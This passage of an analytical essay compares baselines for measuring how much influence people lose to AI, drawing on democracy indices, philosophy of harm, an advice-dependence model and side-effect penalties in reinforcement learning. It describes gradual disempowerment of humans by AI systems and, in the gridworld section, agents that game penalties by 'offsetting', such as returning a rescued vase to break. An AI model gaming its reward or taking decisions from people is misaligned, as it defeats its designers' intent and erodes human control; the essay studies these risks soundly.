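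The same data show how badly a straight line can predict. An analyst in 2003 who extended the rise since 1978 would have expected a score of about 0.49 in 2025. The actual score was about 0.22 lower, because scores began to fall after 25 years of rising. This problem isn't unique to V-Dem's index.

The weighting also changes the result. If every country counts equally, the index peaked at 0.41 in 2012, has since fallen by only 10%, and is back at its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by the size of their economies, it has fallen by more than 36% since 2000 and is at its lowest in over 50 years. Population is the natural weight for a claim about people's influence, but a population-weighted average can fall just because undemocratic countries' populations grow faster, even if no government treats anybody differently.

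Nord and colleagues also note that V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including its scores for the distant past. Anyone who uses it as a baseline should therefore record the edition. Nord and colleagues add that a country can return to an old score without returning to old conditions. The United States is back at its 1965 level, but they call the situation fundamentally different. Elections have largely held up, while legislative checks on the president are at their weakest in over a century.

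### Democracy as an exception

The historical trend depends on how far back it starts, and the last two or three centuries may have been unusual. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that Western states have treated people well over that period because they needed them. He says that states that allowed freedom, private property and self-determination did better because these were the most effective way to produce growth. 80,000 Hours summarises the thesis by saying that democracy might be "a brief historical blip".

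If ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, the long-run norm is a low standard. Suppose everyone else in the invented country settled only 5 decisions in 1726 and for most of the centuries before that. Someone who treats 5 as normal, and the modern period as a departure, would expect the group to drift back towards 5. Against that baseline, a group that settles 25 decisions in 2046 is 20 ahead.

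But a long history sets a low standard only if the analyst expects a return to the old level. A straight line from 5 in 1726 to 30 in 2026 reaches about 32 in 2046, which puts the same group about 7 behind. The two analysts agree about every year up to 2026 but disagree about whether the modern rise will reverse, which is the subject of Duvenaud's argument.

Duvenaud predicts a reversal because, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, he expects AI to end states' need for their citizens. Citizens without work would have to win income from the government through activism, and a state in which 30% or 40% of people had time to protest all day would collapse unless it restricted them. His history is a reason to think that people's influence is fragile, and therefore more important to protect. He doesn't conclude that democracy's rarity makes a reversal acceptable.

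The timing fits Duvenaud's account, since liberal democracy emerged at about the same time as industrial economies. But by V-Dem's measure, the average person's level of democracy fell by 30% between 2003 and 2025, while states still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Being needed evidently isn't enough to keep a country democratic. Duvenaud could reply that it only limits how bad things get, and he does say that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A falling democracy score doesn't contradict that weaker claim.

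### The decline of the aristocracy

One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that groups commonly lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy, for example, lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and few people now regret this. Aristocrats did not necessarily live worse than before, and most other people eventually lived much better. If AI systems came to hold most of the power while people stayed prosperous, the change might be just as ordinary.

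Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. He says the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry growing, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he understands, aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Neither his account nor the objection includes figures on this. On both accounts the aristocracy lost relative power, so the example cannot show that no loss occurred.

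Groups often lose relative power because one group's share can rise only if another's falls. As the aristocracy lost influence, merchants, manufacturers and eventually workers gained it. People as a whole did not lose influence to anything else, which is why the invented country's line stays flat at 100. Past declines of one human group are therefore no precedent for all human groups losing influence at once.

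A gap of zero from a trend baseline means that things went as expected, not that nothing was lost. An 80-year-old who hears as well as other 80-year-olds has normal hearing for her age, but she still hears less than she did at 20. Similarly, if skilled employees lose exactly one decision a year, a line through 2026 and 2031 gives the 20 decisions they actually have in 2046, so their gap is zero. A steady loss of two decisions a year would also leave a gap of zero. A trend baseline is good at detecting a change of pace, and so at showing when something new may have started, but it misses any steady loss.

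Defenders of the objection can say that a relative loss does no harm if people keep their property, since they could live on savings and investments, as retirees do now. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and AI systems own 10%, and both reinvest everything they earn. If people earn 3% a year and AI systems earn 5%, people's wealth grows about 370-fold over two centuries, while their share of capital falls to about 16%. They would be vastly richer but have far less control over what the economy does. Duvenaud doubts that people who neither produce nor decide anything would keep their property in a machine economy, though he admits that this is one of the less certain parts of his argument.

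The strongest part of the objection is its explanation of why nobody mourns the aristocracy. A small group had held far more power than it should have, and many other people gained from its decline. But these reasons concern fairness and welfare, and they would be just as good if the decline had been sudden and unprecedented. They apply to AI only if AI systems have interests that matter morally, a possibility raised in the objection. In that case, a shift of 15 decisions to AI systems could resemble the extension of the vote to people who had lacked it. If AI systems have no such interests, nobody gains from the shift in the way that workers gained from the aristocracy's decline.

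## Comparing with a world without AI

A trend line can show that a group's influence has departed from its earlier path, but not that AI caused the change. The no-AI baseline addresses the cause directly because it includes everything that would have happened to people without AI. Suppose that without AI, owners in the invented country would have settled 50 of every 100 decisions in 2046, skilled employees 35 and everyone else 15.

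| Group | 2026 | 2046 without AI | Actual 2046 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 30 | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Skilled employees | 40 | 35 | 20 | −15 |
| Everyone else | 30 | 15 | 25 | +10 |
| All people together | 100 | 100 | 85 | −15 |

By this baseline, owners and skilled employees are disempowered and everyone else gains, whereas compared with 2026 only owners gained. These numbers could fit a history in which owners were gathering more and more of the country's wealth and, without AI, would have used it to buy newspapers and fund campaigns until most voters decided very little. Instead, autonomous systems took over some investment decisions that owners would have made, and cheap AI assistants helped people who couldn't afford lawyers or lobbyists to organise. Everyone else still lost 5 decisions in twenty years, but without AI they would have lost 15.

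### The counterfactual account of harm

This comparison has the same form as the counterfactual comparative account, a leading philosophical account of harm. On this account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the account more exactly as the claim that an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of the event. A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone, and the closest one is the most similar to what actually happened.

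Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, explains why a legal philosopher would want such a definition. John Stuart Mill held that the only legitimate reason for a criminal prohibition is to prevent harm to others. Feinberg had to define "harm" to assess this principle, and part of his definition was that the victim's interests are in a worse state than they would otherwise have been.

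A simpler account of harm would compare the victim's state before and after the event. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, rejects it because of cases like that of a patient whose disease makes him feel worse and worse. Treatment slows his decline but doesn't stop it, so he ends up worse off than before even though the treatment helped him. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors constant, which is also why medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones.

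Everyone else in the invented country is in a similar position to this patient. Their influence fell from 30 to 25, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that AI reduced it. But it would have fallen to 15 without AI, so by the no-AI baseline, AI helped them keep influence.

Bales also defines disenfranchisement counterfactually, as humanity's loss of the influence it "would otherwise have". This doesn't exactly match the counterfactual account of harm, because philosophers usually apply that account to well-being, and people can lose influence without being worse off. But the structure of the problem doesn't depend on well-being. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) criticise the account in *Plural harm*, and say their central points would also hold, with adjustments, if harm were a matter of rights or physical health.

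Philosophers disagree about whether the comparative account of harm is correct. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes Ben Bradley, who calls attempts to explain harm "a mess". He thinks the counterexamples to the comparative account "seem fatal", but that no other account has gained acceptance. Justin Klocksiem replies to five of the objections in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*. Several of those five concern which alternative situation to compare with, and these apply to influence as much as to harm.

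### Which world?

"Without AI" can describe very different worlds. In one, nobody ever developed AI, so the spam filters and fraud checks that existed long before 2026 would be missing too. In another, development stopped at some date, which the analyst again has to choose, and the effects of earlier systems count as normal. A third lacks only a single firm's system and still has its competitors' products. The comparison could also be with a world where the country had the same technology under stricter rules, or where it reached the best future open to it.

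Suppose the stricter rules require that some person be able to overrule every AI system, so that the systems settle nothing on their own. Owners would then have settled 35 decisions in 2046, skilled employees 35, and everyone else 30.

| Group | Actual 2046 | Without AI | Gap | With stricter rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 40 | 50 | −10 | 35 | +5 |
| Skilled employees | 20 | 35 | −15 | 35 | −15 |
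| Everyone else | 25 | 15 | +10 | 30 | −5 |

Compared with a world without AI, everyone else has gained 10 decisions and owners have lost. Compared with a world with stricter rules, everyone else has lost 5 and owners have gained. The result is the same in both comparisons only for skilled employees. A politician who says that AI gave ordinary people more influence than they would have had can cite the first comparison. An opponent who says that they would have had more if the government had acted can cite the second. Both are right, because the opponent objects to how the country used AI, not to its having AI.

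Bales's "otherwise" could refer to either world. His paper is about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power, so the comparison would be with a world without a takeover. That world could still contain a great deal of AI, as long as people remained in charge of it. On this reading, his baseline is closer to the stricter rules than to a country without AI.

One response is to give up on a single verdict and report only comparisons. Alastair Norcross takes this approach to harm, and Eggleston describes and criticises it in *Some Acts Really Harm*. On Norcross's view, an act can leave someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, but no act harms anyone outright. Applied to influence, this would mean reporting, for example, that everyone else settles 10 more decisions than they would without AI and 5 fewer than they would under stricter rules. That is accurate, but it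 doesn't tell a court or a voter whether there are grounds for complaint. Eggleston defends the standard account, on which some acts simply harm people.

#### Ruling out bad comparisons

Some comparisons are mistaken whatever their purpose. Feinberg discusses an argument about a girl who died at four of a disease. Her parents had not learned about it in advance because a laboratory was negligent. The argument was that she had lost 72.6 years, because her life expectancy was 76.6. But if the laboratory had been careful, her parents would not have conceived her, so she would not have lived for 76.6 years in either case. A skilled employee makes a similar mistake by counting from the 40 decisions the group had in 2026 and saying that AI took away 20. Without AI the group would have had 35, and no change to AI alone would have brought back the other 5.

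The girl's case raises a further problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. People who would not exist without an event cannot have been better off without it. The introduction of AI will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the inhabitants of a world without AI would gradually become different people. This hardly matters for 2046, because nearly every adult then alive was born before 2029 and most would have existed either way, but almost nobody alive in 2126 would have. Feinberg considers Wayne Sumner's suggestion that would help, to compare the child with the one the parents would otherwise have had. He found it attractive but doubted that it matched what people ordinarily mean by harming someone, because the actual child has lost nothing. The scenario makes the same kind of comparison between whole groups, since "everyone else" need not contain the same individuals in both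 worlds.

An alternative can also be too bad to serve as a standard. In Norcross's case, quoted by Immerman, a basketball coach chokes a philosopher in anger. Thanks to anger management classes, he doesn't dismember him, as he otherwise would have. On the simple counterfactual account, the choking does the philosopher no harm. A firm might similarly defend releasing an AI system with weak safeguards by pointing out that its only other plan was to release one with none.

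Feinberg suggests in a footnote that the comparison might instead be with what would have happened "had A acted as he should have". This deals with the cases of the coach and the careless firm. Immerman objects to building morality into the baseline. Suppose a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler. The parent does what a parent should, so a baseline of right conduct implies that the rock doesn't harm the dog, although it obviously does. Immerman would instead say that you harm someone if you make them at all worse off than they would have been had you left them alone.

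His objection also applies to influence. Suppose the government rightly hands missile defence to an autonomous system because human officers react too slowly. People no longer decide when to fire, yet they would have lost nothing compared with the influence they would have had if the government had acted rightly. Whether people have lost influence is a separate question from whether somebody was wrong to cause the loss, so a "stricter rules" baseline should use rules the country might actually have adopted, not the rules it ought to have adopted.

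Immerman's proposal works better for firms than for governments. For a firm, doing nothing means not releasing the system. A government that does nothing lets firms release whatever they like, which in the scenario leads to the actual 2046. So on this proposal, its failure to regulate would harm nobody. Immerman accepts this kind of result for a neglected pet, suggesting that the neglect may be very wrong without being a harm.

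### Lost potential

The most demanding comparison is with the best future humanity could achieve. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI systems directing most economic activity would be "an enormous loss of human potential", even if this never reduced people's quality of life below current levels, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends of their own choosing. They cite Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes, also covers events short of extinction that permanently and drastically destroy the potential for desirable development.

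Judging by lost potential can lead to a different conclusion than judging by the no-AI baseline. Bales describes a case in which people live well on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. Without AI, those people might never have left the solar system, in which case they have lost nothing by the no-AI baseline. But if they could have built AI systems that settled the galaxy on their behalf, they have lost nearly everything they might have had.

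Bradley's best-known objection to the counterfactual account is that it seems to treat failing to benefit someone as harming them. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs, intending to give them to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, but only very slightly. He argues that if the Joker harms Robin by stopping the gift, then so does Batman, because Batman's change of mind leaves Robin without the clubs. Anyone who dislikes this result could modify the account so that only losses above a certain size count as harms.

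Klocksiem replies, as Hanna reports it, that whether we see a harm or a failure to benefit depends on how close the better world was to the actual one. If it was so close that somebody had to intervene to prevent it, we tend to call the intervention a harm, but if somebody would have had to intervene to bring it about, we tend to call the omission a failure to benefit. If the invented country's parliament was about to pass the stricter rules when the AI firms paid enough members to vote against them, everyone else's 5 missing decisions look like a loss. If nobody had ever proposed the rules, the missing decisions look more like a benefit that never came.

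In a later article, Klocksiem also distinguishes between harm occurring and an agent doing harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, in *Doing Harm*, raise several problems for using this distinction to rescue the counterfactual account. The distinction is still useful for thinking about influence, because people could have less influence than they would otherwise have had even if nobody had taken it from them.

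Klocksiem's test poses a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If they are right, a future in which people keep their influence and still get the benefits of advanced AI may not be close, and missing out on it would count as a failure to benefit rather than a harm.

They could answer that potential concerns what remains possible, not what would have happened. A 20-year-old who hasn't yet learned the piano has lost no potential, but one who loses both hands has, even if she would never have taken a lesson. On this view, people's potential is intact in 2046 if they could take back the 15 decisions that AI systems settle. This seems the best way to understand the claim, and it explains why Kulveit and colleagues put so much weight on the loss being permanent.

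Potential is much harder to use as a baseline for groups of people than for humanity as a whole. People together can settle at most 100 decisions, so the gap in 2046 is −15. For separate groups, suppose that each group's best future within reach gives it 60 decisions for owners, 45 for skilled employees and 40 for everyone else. These are three different futures, since the numbers add up to 145. Compared with its own best future, each group in 2046 is disempowered, by 20, 25 and 15 decisions respectively. Any division of 100 decisions would leave at least one group short of its best future. Choosing a single best future for the whole country means deciding how to divide influence, which takes a theory of fairness.

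### When a rival would have done the same

Two competing firms, Alder and Birch, supply the systems that settle 15 decisions without anyone's instructions. Each has half of the ministries' contracts and could quickly take over the rest. If Alder had never existed, Birch would have supplied every ministry, and AI systems would still have settled 15 decisions. The gap is therefore zero for every group compared with a world without Alder, and the same is true for a world without Birch. Neither firm seems to have disempowered anyone, although people would have settled all 100 decisions if neither had existed.

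Philosophers call this overdetermination, when removing one cause changes nothing because another would have had the same effect. In the standard example, two people independently shoot and kill a man at the same moment. If either had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed him, so on the counterfactual account neither of them harmed him, although most people think both did.

Such cases may be common with AI because of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Any firm that replaces people under that pressure can say that a competitor would have done it anyway, and a government can say the same about a rival state.

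Parfit suggested a repair, which Neil Feit developed into an account of plural harm. On this approach, the two shots together harm the man, even if neither does alone, because he would have been better off if neither person had fired. Likewise, Alder and Birch together deprive people of 15 decisions. But the group of causes must not include anything irrelevant. A blackbird was singing nearby, and the man would also have been better off if both shots and the song had been absent. The obvious fix is to count a group only if it contains no smaller group whose absence would also have left the victim better off. This rule counts the two shots as a group and excludes the larger group that adds the blackbird's song.

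Carlson and colleagues argue that this fix has trouble with causes that work only in combination. Two people each inject a victim with a substance that is harmless alone, and the mixture kills him. He would have lived if either injection had been missing, so each injection passes the test by itself, and the pair fails because it contains a smaller group that passes. Yet the two injections clearly harm him together. The same structure can arise with influence. Suppose that Alder's system drafts regulations and Birch's approves them, and that if either system were missing, an official would have to decide. Removing either firm would then restore all 15 decisions, so adding up the two firms' separate effects gives a loss of 30 decisions when people lost only 15. In the earlier case, where each firm could replace the other, adding them up gave zero.

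Feit's version also counts groups made up of smaller harmful groups, so it includes the two injections again. Carlson and colleagues reply with the case of a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. One would have cured it, but two also give him mild heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one pill, so each pill harms him, and on Feit's version the pair does too. Yet without any pills he would still have the headache, so the pair also benefits him. They think nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person.

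They also object that plural accounts can include someone in the group that did harm even if that person played no part in it, which is important for deciding whom to blame. Suppose one person shoots a man dead and a second then shoots the body, and the second would have killed him if the first had not. Plural accounts place both shots in the group that harmed him, though the second shot had no part in his death. In the invented country, suppose Alder has won every contract and Birch has released a competing product that nobody bought. Without Alder, the ministries would have bought from Birch, so plural accounts include Birch in the group that disempowered people, even though none of its systems has ever determined a decision.

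Other philosophers would change the account of harm itself. Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, keeps the comparison but argues that only some acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on what is good or bad for a person in a given situation. If the question is whether ministries should let any system act without instructions, the relevant alternative is presumably that none does, and switching from Alder to Birch is irrelevant. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, give up the comparison and analyse harm as a negative influence on someone's well-being. This fits the common view that both people who shot the man harmed him. But it doesn't provide a baseline, because a firm's negative effect on people's influence is not a measure of how much influence they would otherwise have had.

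Overdetermination is a limited problem for this baseline. The question is whether people have lost influence to all AI systems together, and a comparison with a world without AI gives −15 however many firms compete. Overdetermination causes problems when someone tries to divide the 15 between Alder and Birch, or argues that there was no loss because a competitor would have done the same thing.

Losses that would have happened anyway are harder to deal with. Skilled employees lost 20 decisions between 2026 and 2046, and would have lost 5 of them to lobbying by owners even without AI. If AI systems took all 20, the no-AI baseline still counts only 15. That correctly measures how much difference AI made, but a skilled employee asked what took the group's influence could reasonably say that AI systems took all 20 decisions.

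### Estimating a world that never happened

Nobody can observe what the invented country would be like in 2046 without AI. A medical trial solves the same problem by giving some patients the drug and others none, but there is only one of each country. The nearest substitute is a similar country that bans AI. But its firms would still compete with foreign firms that use AI, and its army would still face foreign armies that do. That country would be a poor control, because its citizens' influence in 2046 would reflect AI elsewhere.

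An analyst could instead extend a past trend to estimate the no-AI world. In the scenario, a line from 2006 gives everyone else 14 decisions in 2046, close to the correct 15. But the same line gives skilled employees 46 instead of 35, and a line from 1986 gives everyone else 32. The analyst in 2046 could not tell which of these estimates was accurate.

The errors could easily be large enough to reverse a verdict. The line that extended V-Dem's democracy scores from 2003 to 2025 missed by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar error here, 22 decisions out of 100, could raise everyone else's no-AI baseline from 15 to as high as 37, which would turn their gain of 10 into a loss of 12.

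The estimate also becomes less reliable over time. In 2027 a world without AI would still look much like the actual one, so an analyst could describe it with some confidence. By 2046 AI might have changed elections, wars and the birth rate, and those changes would have had further effects. It would help if researchers published forecasts of a world without AI now, before anyone knows which estimates will favor them. An AI firm making the forecast in 2046 will have an interest in showing that the alternative was grim.

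### A low standard

Even a perfect estimate of the world without AI might set a very low standard. A future in which three quarters of adults settle 15 of every 100 decisions is bad for democracy, and their gain of 10 is measured against that future. If a coup in 2040 would have left them with 2 of every 100 decisions, AI systems and their owners could take 97 and still leave them better off than without AI.

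Political philosophers have argued over a similar problem about property. John Locke held that people may make unowned land their own by working on it, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick interprets this proviso to mean that taking something out of common use must not make other people worse off. On this reading, nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like for the water. Nozick judges whether people are worse off by comparing their position with the one they would have had if the thing had remained in common use.

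Nozick admits that the choice of baseline needs more investigation than he gives it. He also thinks the baseline is so low, compared with what an economy with private property produces, that owners will rarely violate the proviso except in a catastrophe. He welcomes this result because it leaves most property safe from the objection.

G. A. Cohen argued in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick had chosen the wrong baseline. His argument uses a world of two people, illustrated here with invented numbers. Ann and Bob each grow 10 sacks of grain a year on common land. Ann then takes all the land, organises the work and hires Bob. Together they now grow 30 sacks, of which Ann pays Bob 11 and keeps 19. Bob has one sack more than before, so Ann has satisfied Nozick's proviso.

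But common use was not the only alternative. If Bob could have organised the work equally well and had taken the land first, he might have had the 19 sacks and Ann the 11. If they had owned it jointly, they might have had 15 each. Bob has 1 sack more than under common use, but 8 fewer than if he had taken the land and 4 fewer than under joint ownership. Nozick gives no good reason for considering only the first comparison, which favours Ann. Cohen adds that Bob now has to take orders from her. Nozick's comparison leaves this out because it covers only how well off people are, which is surprising given how much he cares about people running their own lives.

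Both objections apply to an AI firm that defends itself by comparing the present with a world without AI. If the firm says that people are richer, it leaves out who makes the decisions. It might also say that everyone else settles 25 decisions instead of 15, but they would have settled 30 under stricter rules. The firm leaves out that alternative, just as Ann leaves out joint ownership.

Nozick's defenders can reply that Cohen's method would rule out almost every arrangement, because each person can name a different one that would have suited them better. Ann could complain about joint ownership just as Bob complains about working for her. This is a good reason not to compare each person's situation with their own best alternative, but it doesn't show that common use, or a world without AI, is the only standard. Choosing among the alternatives requires a view about what Ann and Bob are each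 entitled to.

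## Baselines in formal models and in studies of AI users

A formula for a loss has to include a baseline, whereas people can argue about Ann and Bob without naming one. Researchers have written several such formulas for AI systems. Most of them measure how well one person or one designer does, not how many collective decisions a group settles, so they can't be applied directly to the invented country, but choosing a baseline raises the same problems.

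### A person with an adviser

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who consults an AI system that can only talk. The system still affects the world, because the person acts on some share of its advice, and that share can grow with use. His index of what the person has lost by time t is:

loss(t) = V_alone(x₀) − E[V_beh(t)]

V is the total value of what happens to the person from some moment on, with later events counting for less. x₀ is the person's situation when the adviser arrives, and the baseline, V_alone(x₀), is the best total they could have reached from there without an adviser. V_beh(t) is the total they can reach from time t on, given their situation by then, the share of advice they follow and what the adviser actually tells them. E is the average over the ways the relationship could have gone. Both totals use u₀, the person's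 goals at the start. A positive result means a loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the gap in the invented country.

Oberman uses the initial person as the reference because the relationship changes the person. He observes that people don't feel a loss when they come to follow more advice or want different things. Suppose an adviser gradually teaches an aspiring novelist to want nothing but films. She is doing very well by her new goals, and giving up writing counts as a loss only by her old ones. Oberman leaves such changes of goals to future work, so in his model a person's goals stay the same. Like the present day, the initial person can in principle be observed.

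His own example is a person who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. Suppose a driver used to find her way alone on 70% of trips. With an assistant she now succeeds on 90%, but without it she would manage only 40%. Suppose also that practice would have raised her rate to 75% if she had never had an assistant.

| Comparison | Calculation | Gap |
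|---|---|---|
| With the assistant now, against alone at the start | 90 − 70 | +20 |
| With the assistant now, against never having had one | 90 − 75 | +15 |
| With the assistant now, against alone now | 90 − 40 | +50 |
| Alone now, against alone at the start | 40 − 70 | −30 |
| Alone now, against never having had an assistant | 40 − 75 | −35 |

If the driver cares only about success on trips, Oberman's index is 70 − 90 = −20, which means no overall loss. But he also splits the index into three parts, one of which shows a loss. The first part is how much worse her situation has become, judged by what she could do in it alone. This is zero if every trip starts afresh. The second is the loss in what she can guarantee, meaning what she would still achieve if the assistant gave the worst possible advice. If she follows every instruction, she can guarantee nothing, so she has lost 70. The third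 is a credit of 90 for the help she actually gets, which brings the total to 0 + 70 − 90 = −20. Oberman points out that a kind adviser does not restore the guarantee, because the person could not resist if the kindness stopped. In Barry's terms, much of the driver's success is now luck.

The model also assumes that someone who stops following advice performs as well as she did before relying on the assistant. If the driver's phone battery dies, the model predicts that she will succeed on 70% of trips, but she will manage only 40%. Oberman acknowledges that unaided skill fades with disuse while the baseline stays fixed, and he says that modelling the decline would add a further loss. One safeguard he studies, regularly wiping accumulated reliance, would stop her deferring to the assistant but would not restore her skill.

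Lowering the baseline to her current skill would make matters worse. The index would be 40 − 90 = −50, so the assistant would look more valuable the more skill she lost. It seems better to keep the baseline at 70 and report her unaided success separately.

Like any before-and-after comparison, the index also counts changes the assistant didn't cause. If a flood destroys the main bridge and the share of trips that succeed without an assistant falls from 70% to 60%, the index records a loss of 10 for a driver who owns an assistant but ignores it.

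### Doing nothing as a baseline

Researchers on the side effects of AI systems had already met this problem. Their usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which designers train an AI agent by rewarding it for success at a task. An agent that has to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because nobody included vases in the reward. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

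total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state is from the baseline state, and β sets how much that matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured d by lost options. Suppose the room has ten possible states. If the agent could have reached eight of them from the baseline state but can now reach only six of those eight, the penalty is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. They compared three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They scaled the results so that 1 is the best performance and 0 is the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

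The simplest baseline is the starting state, which corresponds to the present-day baseline. It penalises the agent even for changes it did not cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt. With the lost-options penalty and this baseline, the agent did so and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

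Inaction from the start corresponds to the no-AI baseline. It is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline the agent isn't penalised when the person eats the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. But the agent can be penalised for achieving what its designers wanted. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the conveyor belt, and the designers reward the agent for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. When the penalty also covered reversible changes, the agent learned to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

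Stepwise inaction, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue later. This resembles the method of the office that compared each group's influence with the last review, except that the penalties add up. An agent that took one decision a year away from skilled employees would be penalized for all 20 decisions.

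On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen with and without the action if the agent did nothing afterwards. The driver's fading skill is also a delayed effect, since each trip with directions leaves her slightly worse at finding her way. Comparing only today's trip with and without the assistant gives a gap of +50 and misses the decline. With the simulation added, the stepwise baseline and the lost-options penalty did well in all three main gridworlds.

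Doing nothing is not always harmless, however. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does not count as harm. An institution that depends on AI can end up in the same position. If ministries in 2046 can no longer pay pensions without their AI systems, switching the systems off would be a disaster, and almost anything the systems do will look good by comparison.

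Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that people sometimes want an effect undone. They discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which may let in wind that knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline gives the agent the same one-time penalty for opening the door whether or not it closes the door behind it. A baseline of inaction from the start would reward closing the door, but also putting the rescued vase back on the belt. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that separates these two cases.

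They also point out that in a chaotic environment almost any action eventually changes everything. An agent whose movements alter next month's weather would incur a penalty for every step and might learn to do nothing. A country with AI would likewise differ from one without it in countless ways, most of which are neither gains nor losses of influence.

Later researchers have mostly chosen among these baselines or restricted the problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but penalises only harmful changes. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets the parties to a contract agree in advance what counts as doing nothing and which external systems, such as ledgers and databases, to monitor for changes. That could work for an agent that issues refunds, but no one could write such a contract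 for a society. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that impact measures have so far been limited to simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require an observer to see the whole state.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also use a world without the agent as a baseline, but only to separate beneficial from detrimental performance. They total the value of each history, with and without the agent, starting when the agent becomes available and judging by the designer's preferences. A flood that would have come anyway therefore lowers both totals. They reject the best achievable result as a baseline because an agent can fall short of it and still do a lot of good, which is also a reason to be careful with lost potential as a standard.

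But a robot that knocks over a vase also leaves the world below the no-agent level, and that is not a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Suppose the world is worth 100 without the agent, 0 if it becomes an arbitrary jumble, and 70 with the agent. The agent has then undone 30% of the difference between the two reference points. With a single baseline, the loss could be expressed only as a raw number.

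### Harm below a default

All of these baselines describe a past or hypothetical state of the world. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, also allows the baseline to be a norm, such as the care that a patient is entitled to expect. Roughly, they say that an event harms someone if it causes the outcome to be worse for that person than this baseline, a default level that can vary with the context.

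Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an AI system that reads brain scans and is more accurate overall than doctors. It misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family says that a human would probably have found the tumour, and compares his death with the life he would have had. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, so the only relevant comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. The two sides might agree on every fact about the scan, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern treat their dispute as one about the default. They take the same view of disagreement about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain.

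A low outcome counts as harm only if the event caused it. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. He would have been hurt much worse if the car had done nothing. If the default is arriving unhurt, Bob falls below it. But if every other action open to the car would have been worse for him, it is hard to say that steering into the fence caused the shortfall. Bob replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. Changing the default would not settle whether he is right about what would have happened.

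Their definition of causation also helps with cases where a rival would have done the same. For example, a military drone might bomb a refugee camp by mistake, moments before rebels would have killed everyone there. On the simple counterfactual account, the drone harmed nobody. Halpern's definition allows an analyst to remove one event while keeping other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not in fact attack, so if the analyst keeps that fixed and removes the bombing, the refugees survive. The bombing therefore caused their deaths. The same applies to Alder and Birch, because Birch in fact supplied only half of the ministries. If the analyst keeps that fixed and removes Alder, people make the other half's decisions, so Alder did cause a loss.

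The choice of default remains open. For everyone else in the invented country, the default could be the 30 decisions they had in 2026, the 15 they would have had without AI, or the number somebody thinks they are owed. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern consider this openness a strength, and it does help people understand a dispute. But a regulator who has to decide the case still needs a reason to prefer one default.

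### What a person would otherwise have decided

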